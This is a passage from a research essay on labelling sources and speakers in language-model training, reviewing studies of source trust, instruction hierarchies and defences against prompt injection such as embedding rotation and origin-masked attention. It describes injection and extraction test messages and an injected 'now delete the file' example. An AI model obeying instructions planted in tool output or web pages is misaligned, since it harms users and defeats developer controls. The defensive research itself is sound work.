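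The team then compared two remedies for plausible errors whose positions they knew exactly. The first masked the loss at those positions. The second marked each wrong token with a reliability flag that the model could see when predicting later tokens. They measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text.

| Remedy | Damage recovered, GPT-2 | Damage recovered, SmolLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss masking | −13% | −0.3% |
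| Reliability flag | 39% | 41% |

A source label is much less precise than this flag. The label covers a whole document, most of which may be true, and nobody knows in advance which words are wrong, so the gain from labelling a doubtful source would probably be well below 40%. But the comparison suggests that labelling the source's text is better than only masking its loss.

None of these experiments shows that source labels change what a model believes after ordinary pretraining. A direct test would plant invented facts on pages from domains with good and bad records, train one model with domain labels and one without, and test both on the facts without naming a source. A second pair of runs, with the facts swapped between domains, would rule out the explanation that some facts are easier to remember.

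### Models trained without deliberate labels

Ordinary models already respond to the names of sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The team measured how attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

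These preferences can be very strong for real news brands. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models images of a news article, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether it came from a credible source. In their main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the average score corresponded to a 99.8% chance of "yes" for the New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of eight outlets closely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news organisations (rank correlation 0.88).

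The team then compared well-sourced articles with versions that relied on anonymous claims and sensational wording. The outlet's brand affected the score 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. A separate question showed that the model could identify which articles cited named sources, so it detected the evidence but gave it less weight. The brand outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models tested. A reporter's byline did not outweigh it in any of them, which suggests that models learn much more about outlets than about individual journalists.

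Knowing which source is better doesn't guarantee that a model will act on that knowledge. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents in the style of various websites, each with a web address, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy ones. The table shows error rates for documents in the style of the message board 4chan. In the second and third rows, the model also had a document in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica.

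| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered from the 4chan document when it should have abstained | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Failed to give Britannica's answer when the two disagreed | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Let the 4chan document influence a summary | 19.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked. They did well when two documents disagreed, but most used the bad source's answer when it was the only one available.

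In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) compared reliability and popularity as possible causes of a model's trust in a news outlet. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then asked again after showing them a number attributed to one of 132 real outlets. The correlation between how far the answer moved and the outlet's reliability was only 0.03, and the correlation with its popularity was 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false numbers but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

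When asked to rate each outlet first, the models gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with professional ones. The change in a model's answer correlated at 0.46 with that model's own rating of the outlet. The models therefore had only a rough idea of which outlets were reliable and made only partial use of it.

Models only sometimes make good use of a source's reliability when the prompt states it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. As its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed it rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed low-rated and high-rated sources about equally often. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described it as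 right 0% of the time, which should have counted against that answer. These tests predate the strongest current models, so the error rates may be out of date.

Part of the pattern may arise because training text lacks web addresses. Such text contains a lot about the New York Times but often doesn't show which articles the newspaper published. A model can learn an outlet's reputation from what others write, and famous outlets attract the most writing, but it has little chance to compare the outlet's own claims with later evidence. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest pretraining with metadata as a remedy. This could improve a model's knowledge of sources, but it might not make the model use that knowledge when processing a document in a prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found their effect in what a model stored during training. When they put the definitions in the same text as the questions, the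 model used them but didn't learn to favour one tag in later training.

### Copies can look like agreement

If training rewards agreement, a widely copied source may look reliable. Suppose source B's claims agree with independent documents 60% of the time, but half of the other documents on each subject are copies of B. B then appears to be 80% reliable.

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition in a prompt can reverse a model's preferences. They compared a government table with a conflicting one from social media. Showing the social media table twice, attributed to two different users, moved the models' preferences by an average of 34 percentage points. Repeating it with the same user moved them by 30 points, although this added no new source. When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of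 sources.

Deduplication removes many exact copies before training, and a label for the original publisher can show that forty sites depend on one agency. Rewritten copies are harder to catch. Further training can also reduce a model's response to repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

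Consistent falsehoods are a more basic problem. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct and possible wrong solutions. Copying the training frequencies would have given 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the correct share was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the correct solution. Solutions that followed one other false rule got slightly less probability than the correct ones, but that rule changed only the first step of each calculation.

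A network of websites that all repeat the same false story resembles the consistent errors. Source labels would help only if the corpus also contained documents that depend on what really happened, such as inspection records or election results. Then a model could learn that the network's sites agree with each other but not with other sources.

### Reputations change

Suppose Newsrelay was right 95% of the time for ten years, then changed owners and was right 60% of the time for one year. With the same number of articles each year, its overall accuracy would be 92%, which is far too high an estimate for a new article. A date beside the domain would let a model learn the site's reliability in each period separately, although it would have less evidence for the recent one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each tag a fixed reliability, so their results don't show how quickly a model would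 adjust to a change.

A change in a source's reliability after training is harder to handle, because the training data can't reflect it. A developer could put a current rating in the prompt, but models don't yet respond consistently to stated reliability. Retraining on newer text would be more thorough but more expensive.

Reliability also depends on the subject. As Ashkinaze and colleagues point out, a website about medicines is more credible on drugs than on films, but ratings for each combination of source and subject aren't available at scale. A model trained with domain labels could learn these differences from the text if it saw enough checkable claims on each subject. Some claims have no accepted answer to check them against. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compares natural and spiritual explanations of the same event from informants with identical records, and doesn't count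 it as an error if an informant's record matters less for the spiritual explanations.

### Trusted labels on false text

The more a model relies on a label, the more an attacker gains by forging it. In Liao and Cao's experiment, the poorly sourced articles still received an average score equivalent to an 83% chance of "yes" when they appeared under a trusted brand. Telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the brand's advantage by 89%, but it also makes the model discard useful information about the source.

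A better defence is to use reserved tokens here, as in training. A browsing tool can use them to record the address it fetched a page from. A newspaper's name inside the page would then be only a claim about the source. This doesn't protect a model that anyone can download and run, since its users can insert any label they like, as they do when they steer it with a web address. It also fails when someone breaks into the real newspaper's site.

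The model therefore needs to keep checking the content. The experiments with unreliable tags suggest a way to encourage this, since the tag had less influence when it was less dependable. Training could include some correctly labelled articles that came from good sources but turned out to be wrong, with the corrections nearby. Adding random false labels would also make the model rely less on labels, but it would weaken the signal the labels were meant to provide. False bylines already in the crawl weaken that signal too.

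### Who decides which sources are reliable

A label such as "high quality" builds somebody's judgement into the training data. Liao and Cao acknowledge that the ratings they used are contested and centred on English-language media. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that Lin and colleagues built in 2023 from several sets of ratings, which broadly agreed with one another. Combining ratings makes the result less dependent on one organisation, but raters can agree because they share assumptions.

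Schuster and colleagues argue that no single ranking of sources suits every context. They think it is generally good to trust institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that marginalised people may know things the official account leaves out. In the bridge example, a model that always favours the ministry would dismiss rivet77, who may have inspected the bridge for ten years.

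Labels that only identify the source avoid part of the problem. The domain "newsrelay.example" contains no rating, so the model has to work out from other documents how much to rely on it. But its judgement then depends on which documents are in the corpus. If the corpus contains a thousand ministry statements and one independent inspection report, the ministry will seem reliable mostly because its statements agree with each other.

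Before training, a team could measure a source's accuracy by checking a sample of its claims against outcomes the source doesn't control. The team could check a forecast against the recorded weather, for example, or a claim about a bridge against a later inspection by another body. If the team published the sample and the checks, critics could repeat the measurement with evidence they consider fairer. Many political and moral claims have no such outcome, and for those a high rate of agreement would show only which views are common in the corpus.

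## What a model could learn about whose instructions count

A source can be reliable without having the right to give a model orders. Chat models already have role tags, which show whose instructions count, but they usually learn to use them only after pretraining. Speaker labels in pretraining might make models rely on these tags more, though there may be easier ways to get the same result.

### Role tags

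A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and software inserts reserved tokens, called tags here, to mark where each part begins. The system tag marks the developer's standing instructions, and the user tag marks what a person types. The tool tag marks text that a program returns, such as a web page, and the assistant tag marks the model's replies.

The tags also imply a ranking. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model's provider sets rules that nobody else can override. Developers add instructions within those rules, and users rank below developers. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, call this a "chain of command". Data such as a retrieved web page ranks below instructions from all three.

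Models learn this ranking in post-training from examples in which a developer's instruction contradicts a lower-ranked one and the model has to follow the developer's. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset built for this kind of training.

The tags had little influence on several models from 2024. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by putting one formatting requirement, such as "at least 10 sentences", in the system message and a contradictory one in the user message. The models could follow a single requirement 75–91% of the time, but when two conflicted, they followed only the developer's in 10–46% of cases on average. Numbering the requirements and stating in the user message which one took priority worked better than relying on the tags, raising the range to 52–81%.

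According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models identify who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its tag.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

A model can behave better after training on role conflicts without having learned to use the tags. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of GPT-3.5 that had received such training. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made one. An extra line cancelled the restriction. The model should follow that line only if it comes from the developer, not the user.

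The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before the training, the rates were 100% and 74%. The training seems to have taught the model to reject the wording wherever it appeared, which made it less sensitive to roles.

The team then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as data or as a request. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". The team tested with messages from online games in which players try to get round a model's instructions.

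These examples improved the results, but the model had partly learned to recognise typical tasks. When the team swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies stayed largely the same. For instance, it still treated a request to check grammar as an instruction, because grammar checks had been instructions in training. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this.

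| Test messages | Resisted before training | Ordinary examples | With swapped examples added | Ordinary examples with a position gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The model then learned another shortcut, giving priority to whatever was closest to the beginning of the text. In a simplified version of the task, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when the team inserted a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. Blank tokens in the same place also weakened the instruction, so at least part of the drop came from the instruction's distance from the beginning rather than the meaning of the added sentences.

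The last column of the table shows a remedy that doesn't depend on finding each shortcut. Models give every token a position number, and the team left a gap in the numbering between the two messages. If the system message ended at position 100, the user message might start at 613. Every token's position then carried information about its role. Training the tag tokens more intensively had hardly any effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that models handle these tags poorly because pretraining data contain so little text in that format.

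### The case for labels in pretraining

People discussing role tags online have developed that suspicion into an argument. They argue that habits from pretraining tend to survive later training. In pretraining, style is the main clue to who is speaking, so a model learns to judge by style. When tags arrive in post-training, they nearly always match the style of the text, so post-training does not push the model to rely on the tags instead. They propose labelling speakers in pretraining and later adding examples in which the tag and the style disagree.

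Some evidence suggests that early habits last. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They inserted short first-person reflections, written by another model, into about a tenth of the documents. Each reflection followed a special assistant token and judged the preceding text by a written set of values. One version of the model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage. Both then had the same post-training.

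The version with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and it kept its lead after further training on chemistry texts. However, the version with late reflections was at least as good at refusing harmful requests, so timing doesn't matter for every behaviour. The experiment also concerned values, whereas a habit of recognising speakers by their style may be easier or harder to change.

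Style is a strong clue to a speaker's role in a chat, where a user's question rarely resembles the output of a weather service, but a much weaker clue to the speaker's identity. Even Claude Fable 5.2 named the right user for only 31% of recent Reddit comments, and a reply such as "I agree" could come from anyone in a thread. Forum threads and debates would therefore give a model many examples in which the label adds information that the style doesn't provide.

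The claim that a model has no reason to use a redundant tag is easy to express in numbers. Suppose the model has to decide whether to follow a piece of text, and its style and tag always agree. A model that uses only style can reach a loss of zero, and so can one that uses only the tag. If they disagree in 2% of examples and the tag is always right, the best a style-only model can do is

H(0.02) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits per decision

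A model that uses the tag can still reach zero, so training now favours the tag.

This applies better to post-training than to pretraining. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, as in much post-training, the loss covered only the model's reply, and by then the model had read the whole message and could use its style. In pretraining, the loss also covers the message itself, so a label placed before the message helps the model predict the first words, before any style is apparent. Using the label therefore lowers the loss even if the label always agrees with the style that follows.

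Even if a model uses a label to predict words, the label may not control its behaviour later. In Minder and colleagues' pretraining data, the assistant token always came before a reflection in the same style. Using that token again in post-training made little difference, but post-training on replies that resembled the reflections brought out the early model's advantage in the dilemmas.

Another of their tests suggests that labels introduced only in post-training can matter. When the team replaced the assistant token with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time, refusals broke down in all the models, including those whose pretraining data lacked the token. The models' values barely changed. The refusals had come to depend on the token, although the unfamiliar format may have caused part of the breakdown.

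The case for mismatched examples is therefore stronger than the case for early labels. Wang and colleagues' swapped examples raised one score from 33% to 96% without a change to pretraining. But the examples corrected only the shortcut they were designed for, and nobody can list every shortcut in advance. Early labels would be worth the trouble if they made a model use tags in situations the mismatched examples don't cover.

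### Adding a signal to every token later

A rival approach leaves pretraining alone and makes the label harder to overlook. A model begins by converting each token into an embedding, or list of numbers. A word normally gets the same embedding in a request as in a web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embedding for tokens that belong to data, splitting it into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), a rotation by 90 degrees. The software that assembles the prompt decides which tokens are data, so nothing written in a document can change its label.

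The team applied the method to six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions. To test them, the team put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. Models with the rotation scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than models with special tokens and a written explanation of which part was which.

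On four further tests with instructions hidden in data, models followed the hidden instructions less often, with average rates falling from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. This is a clear improvement, but the models were still far from reliable on the harder tests.

One experiment kept the words of a hidden instruction the same but gave them the unrotated embeddings that mark instructions. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often, so the label itself affected behaviour.

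This is a problem for the argument for early labels, because the training included neither labels in pretraining nor deliberately mismatched examples. A model may use a redundant label if the label is easy enough to read. The form of the label also matters. An earlier method, which adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding instead of rotating the embedding, produced no consistent improvement. A classifier could read that label perfectly at the model's first layer, but at later layers the classifier did only about as well as it did on an ordinary model.

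Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and restricted what a model can read. They gave each token one of four labels: system, the model's own text, user or other permitted content, and untrusted content. The labels affect attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. It normally scores each earlier token by its content, and Zhang and colleagues add a term *B* for the two labels:

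score = match between the contents + *B*(label of current token, label of earlier token)

*B* is strongly negative when the assistant's or user's tokens attend to earlier untrusted ones. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a *B* of −10 would make an untrusted token's weight about 22,000 times smaller relative to the others.

The team added these labels to four pretrained models and trained the models on 105,000 general examples, then on about 60,000 more. About 24,000 of the second set contained an untrusted instruction that the model had to ignore. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B followed untrusted instructions.

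| Version | Examples like those in training | Unfamiliar classification tasks | Unfamiliar maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Same final training, no origin labels | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Origin labels | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Origin labels, with *B* removed for the test | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

The last row is the most informative. The embeddings still contained the labels, but without *B* the model followed untrusted instructions more often than the original did. It had depended on having little access to those instructions, and had not learned to read and decline them.

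In the training data, only the planted instruction had the untrusted label, and the document around it counted as permitted. In a real application, nobody has marked which sentence of a web page is the planted one. If the whole page is labelled untrusted, the model can't summarise it, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that a model could be trained with these labels from the start of pretraining, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

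Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can guarantee perfect separation in ordinary models. Suppose someone has to tell from a model's internal state whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and both are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. A TV of 0.98 would mean an error rate of at least 1%.

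The embeddings of single words certainly overlap, because "the" has the same embedding wherever it occurs. Pant and colleagues assume that the later states that control a model's actions overlap too. This may be wrong, because a reserved tag can change every state that follows it. They treat such tags as forgeable, but developers can prevent anyone else from inserting them.

The argument also doesn't apply to systems that block attention by construction, process trusted and untrusted text separately, or leave permissions to outside software. ASIDE doesn't meet the argument's assumption of shared embeddings, although its label only gives the model information and doesn't force it to behave differently. The argument would still apply to speaker labels written into pretraining text. They could make errors rarer but couldn't rule them out.

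### Orders in human text

If a team did label speakers in pretraining, the text would contain many examples of people following instructions from someone with authority. In a court transcript, a judge tells a witness to answer, and the next line is the answer. On GitHub, a project's owner asks for a change, and the contributor submits a new version. A forum moderator tells two people to drop a subject, and they do.

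The same words can have very different effects depending on who says them. Suppose the chair of a parliament and an ordinary member say "Please sit down" equally often, and speakers obey the chair 90% of the time and the member 20% of the time. Without a speaker label, a model's best prediction is a 55% chance of obedience, with an average loss of 0.99 bits. With the label, the loss falls to 0.60 bits. The model can't identify the speaker from style, since the words are identical.

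But whether people obey doesn't depend only on authority. A heckler ignores the chair, and a clerk transfers money on a confident fraudster's instructions. A model that learns to predict obedience learns who has influence, which can differ from who has the right to give orders. Transcripts also omit much of what happens. If a judge orders a witness to return the next day, the record of that hearing can't show whether the witness came.

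A label that gives a speaker's office leaves out the limits of their authority. Peter Aune, the transport minister, can close a bridge but can't decide who speaks next in parliament. A model might learn such limits from the surrounding text if the corpus contained enough cases of people overstepping them.

None of these speakers corresponds to an AI's user. A user can ask for a recipe, a legal summary and a bug fix within ten minutes, under rules set by a company that isn't part of the conversation. A customer talking to a shop assistant who follows a manager's rules is a fairly close match, but few such conversations are on record. Collections of real chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, do include users, but they also contain earlier models' mistakes about whom to obey.

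Learning from human ranks could even make a model worse at using role tags. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a test that puts conflicting requirements in a single user message and attributes, for example, one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Other versions contrast a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, or 90% of surveyed experts with a minority. The mention of a chief executive is only a claim inside the message. A user may well want the model to follow the executive's requirement, but if the same claim appeared on a web page, it should give the page no authority. A model that had read thousands of labelled examples of employees obeying executives might follow the page anyway.

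### Reliable sources that may not give orders

A role tag combines two things that a model needs to know separately: where the text came from and whether it may give instructions.

| | May instruct the assistant | May not instruct the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually right | A user asking about their own field | A calculator's result, an official inspection report |
| Often wrong | A user who misremembers when the bridge closed | An anonymous comment on the article |

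Even if a calculator is always right, the assistant should not delete anything if the calculator's output ends with "now delete the file". The user in the bottom row has the date wrong but is still entitled to a summary, so the assistant should correct the date and write the summary.

The tool tag is especially broad, since it can cover both a calculation the assistant has just run and a page by a stranger. If post-training rewards a model for relying on tools, the model may also learn to obey them. Zhang and colleagues' labels have a similar problem. They put the user's requests and permitted documents in one category, so an instruction in a permitted document has the same label as an instruction from the user.

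Separate labels would fix this. One could name the source, which the model could use to judge reliability, as it might learn to do from web domains in pretraining. Another could mark whether the model should follow instructions in the text. Only the application can set this second label, because it can change from task to task. If a user says "follow the steps in this manual", the model should follow the manual's instructions for that task, but only those the user could have given directly.

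### Marking the AI's own voice

A related question is whose voice the assistant should take as its own. Pretraining text contains millions of voices, and post-training normally has to build an assistant out of them. Minder and colleagues' reflections add a voice with known values and mark it with its own token.

Writing the reflections in the first person seems to matter. In tests, a smaller model trained on third-person reflections understood the written values only about as well as an ordinary model. The early reflections also affected how the model spoke in conversation. After the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values, the model with early reflections still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did because it had never seen the article.

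Another idea is to put special tokens around text about AI systems. Pretraining data include stories about machines that deceive people, and a model might take them as descriptions of itself. Removing that text would keep the model from learning about AI. If developers mark the text with tokens instead, the model could still learn what the stories contain, and developers could give the assistant a different token and a different character.

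Whether a model would respect that boundary is uncertain, because the token would always accompany the same kind of content. The experiment with the assistant token suggests that the model might respond mainly to the content. A classifier would also have to identify which texts are about AI, and its labels would be circular, like any labels inferred from the text alone.

Text by other AI systems is now common on the web, and it needs a different label from the assistant's own text. If it all had the assistant's token, the model would learn to treat any chatbot's output as an example of how it should behave.

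### A test of early labels

An experiment could compare labels added in pretraining with labels added in post-training. A team would pretrain one model on text with speaker labels and another on the same text without them. It would then post-train each model in two ways, both with role tags but only one with mismatched examples. A mismatched example might be a web page that reads like a user's request, which the model should not follow, or a user's request written like an encyclopedia entry, which it should follow.

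The main measurement would be the tag effect, or how much behaviour changes when only the tag does:

tag effect = share of instructions followed with the user tag − share followed with the tool tag

Suppose a model follows 90% of instructions under the user tag and 80% of the same instructions under the tool tag, so the effect of the tag is 10 points. If rewriting the instructions in the style of a reference work, with the user tag unchanged, lowers the rate from 90% to 30%, the effect of style is 60 points, and the model is relying mostly on style. The team should also remove the tag and check whether the rate changes, because if it doesn't, the model was not using the tag.

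The two views predict different tag effects on kinds of mismatch that were not in the training data:

| Speaker labels in pretraining | Mismatched examples later | If labels have to come early | If late labels are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Small | Small |
| No | Yes | Small | Large |
| Yes | No | Small | Small |
| Yes | Yes | Large | Large |

The second row distinguishes between them. Testing on new kinds of mismatch is essential because Wang and colleagues' model did well until the main instruction was no longer at the beginning.

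This is a proposal. Of the experiments described here, Minder and colleagues' own is the closest to it. They compared early with late exposure and changed the token at test time, but their token marked one artificial voice instead of many real speakers, and they did not combine the timing comparison with mismatched examples.

As a control, another pretraining run should have the same labels shuffled among speakers, since Fan and colleagues found that even five identical tokens before every document raised benchmark scores. A further run should get the labelled text only at the end of pretraining, to separate the effect of timing from that of having labels at all. The team should also add ASIDE's rotation to the model without early labels. If that model used its tags just as well on new mismatches, labelling speakers in pretraining would be unnecessary for this purpose.

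The comparison needs only two pretraining runs, because each model can go through both kinds of post-training. With three random seeds, it would take six runs, or roughly 9,000 GPU-hours for models like the 1.6-billion-parameter one that Gao and colleagues trained. With 5,000 test prompts per condition, the margin of error for each rate would be at most 1.4 percentage points.

A negative result at that size would not rule out a benefit from early labels in larger models. On Minder and colleagues' moral dilemmas, early reflections helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens by only about 4 points, compared with 19 points for their larger model. If the small models showed no benefit from early labels, the team should repeat at least the two conditions with mismatched examples at the larger size.
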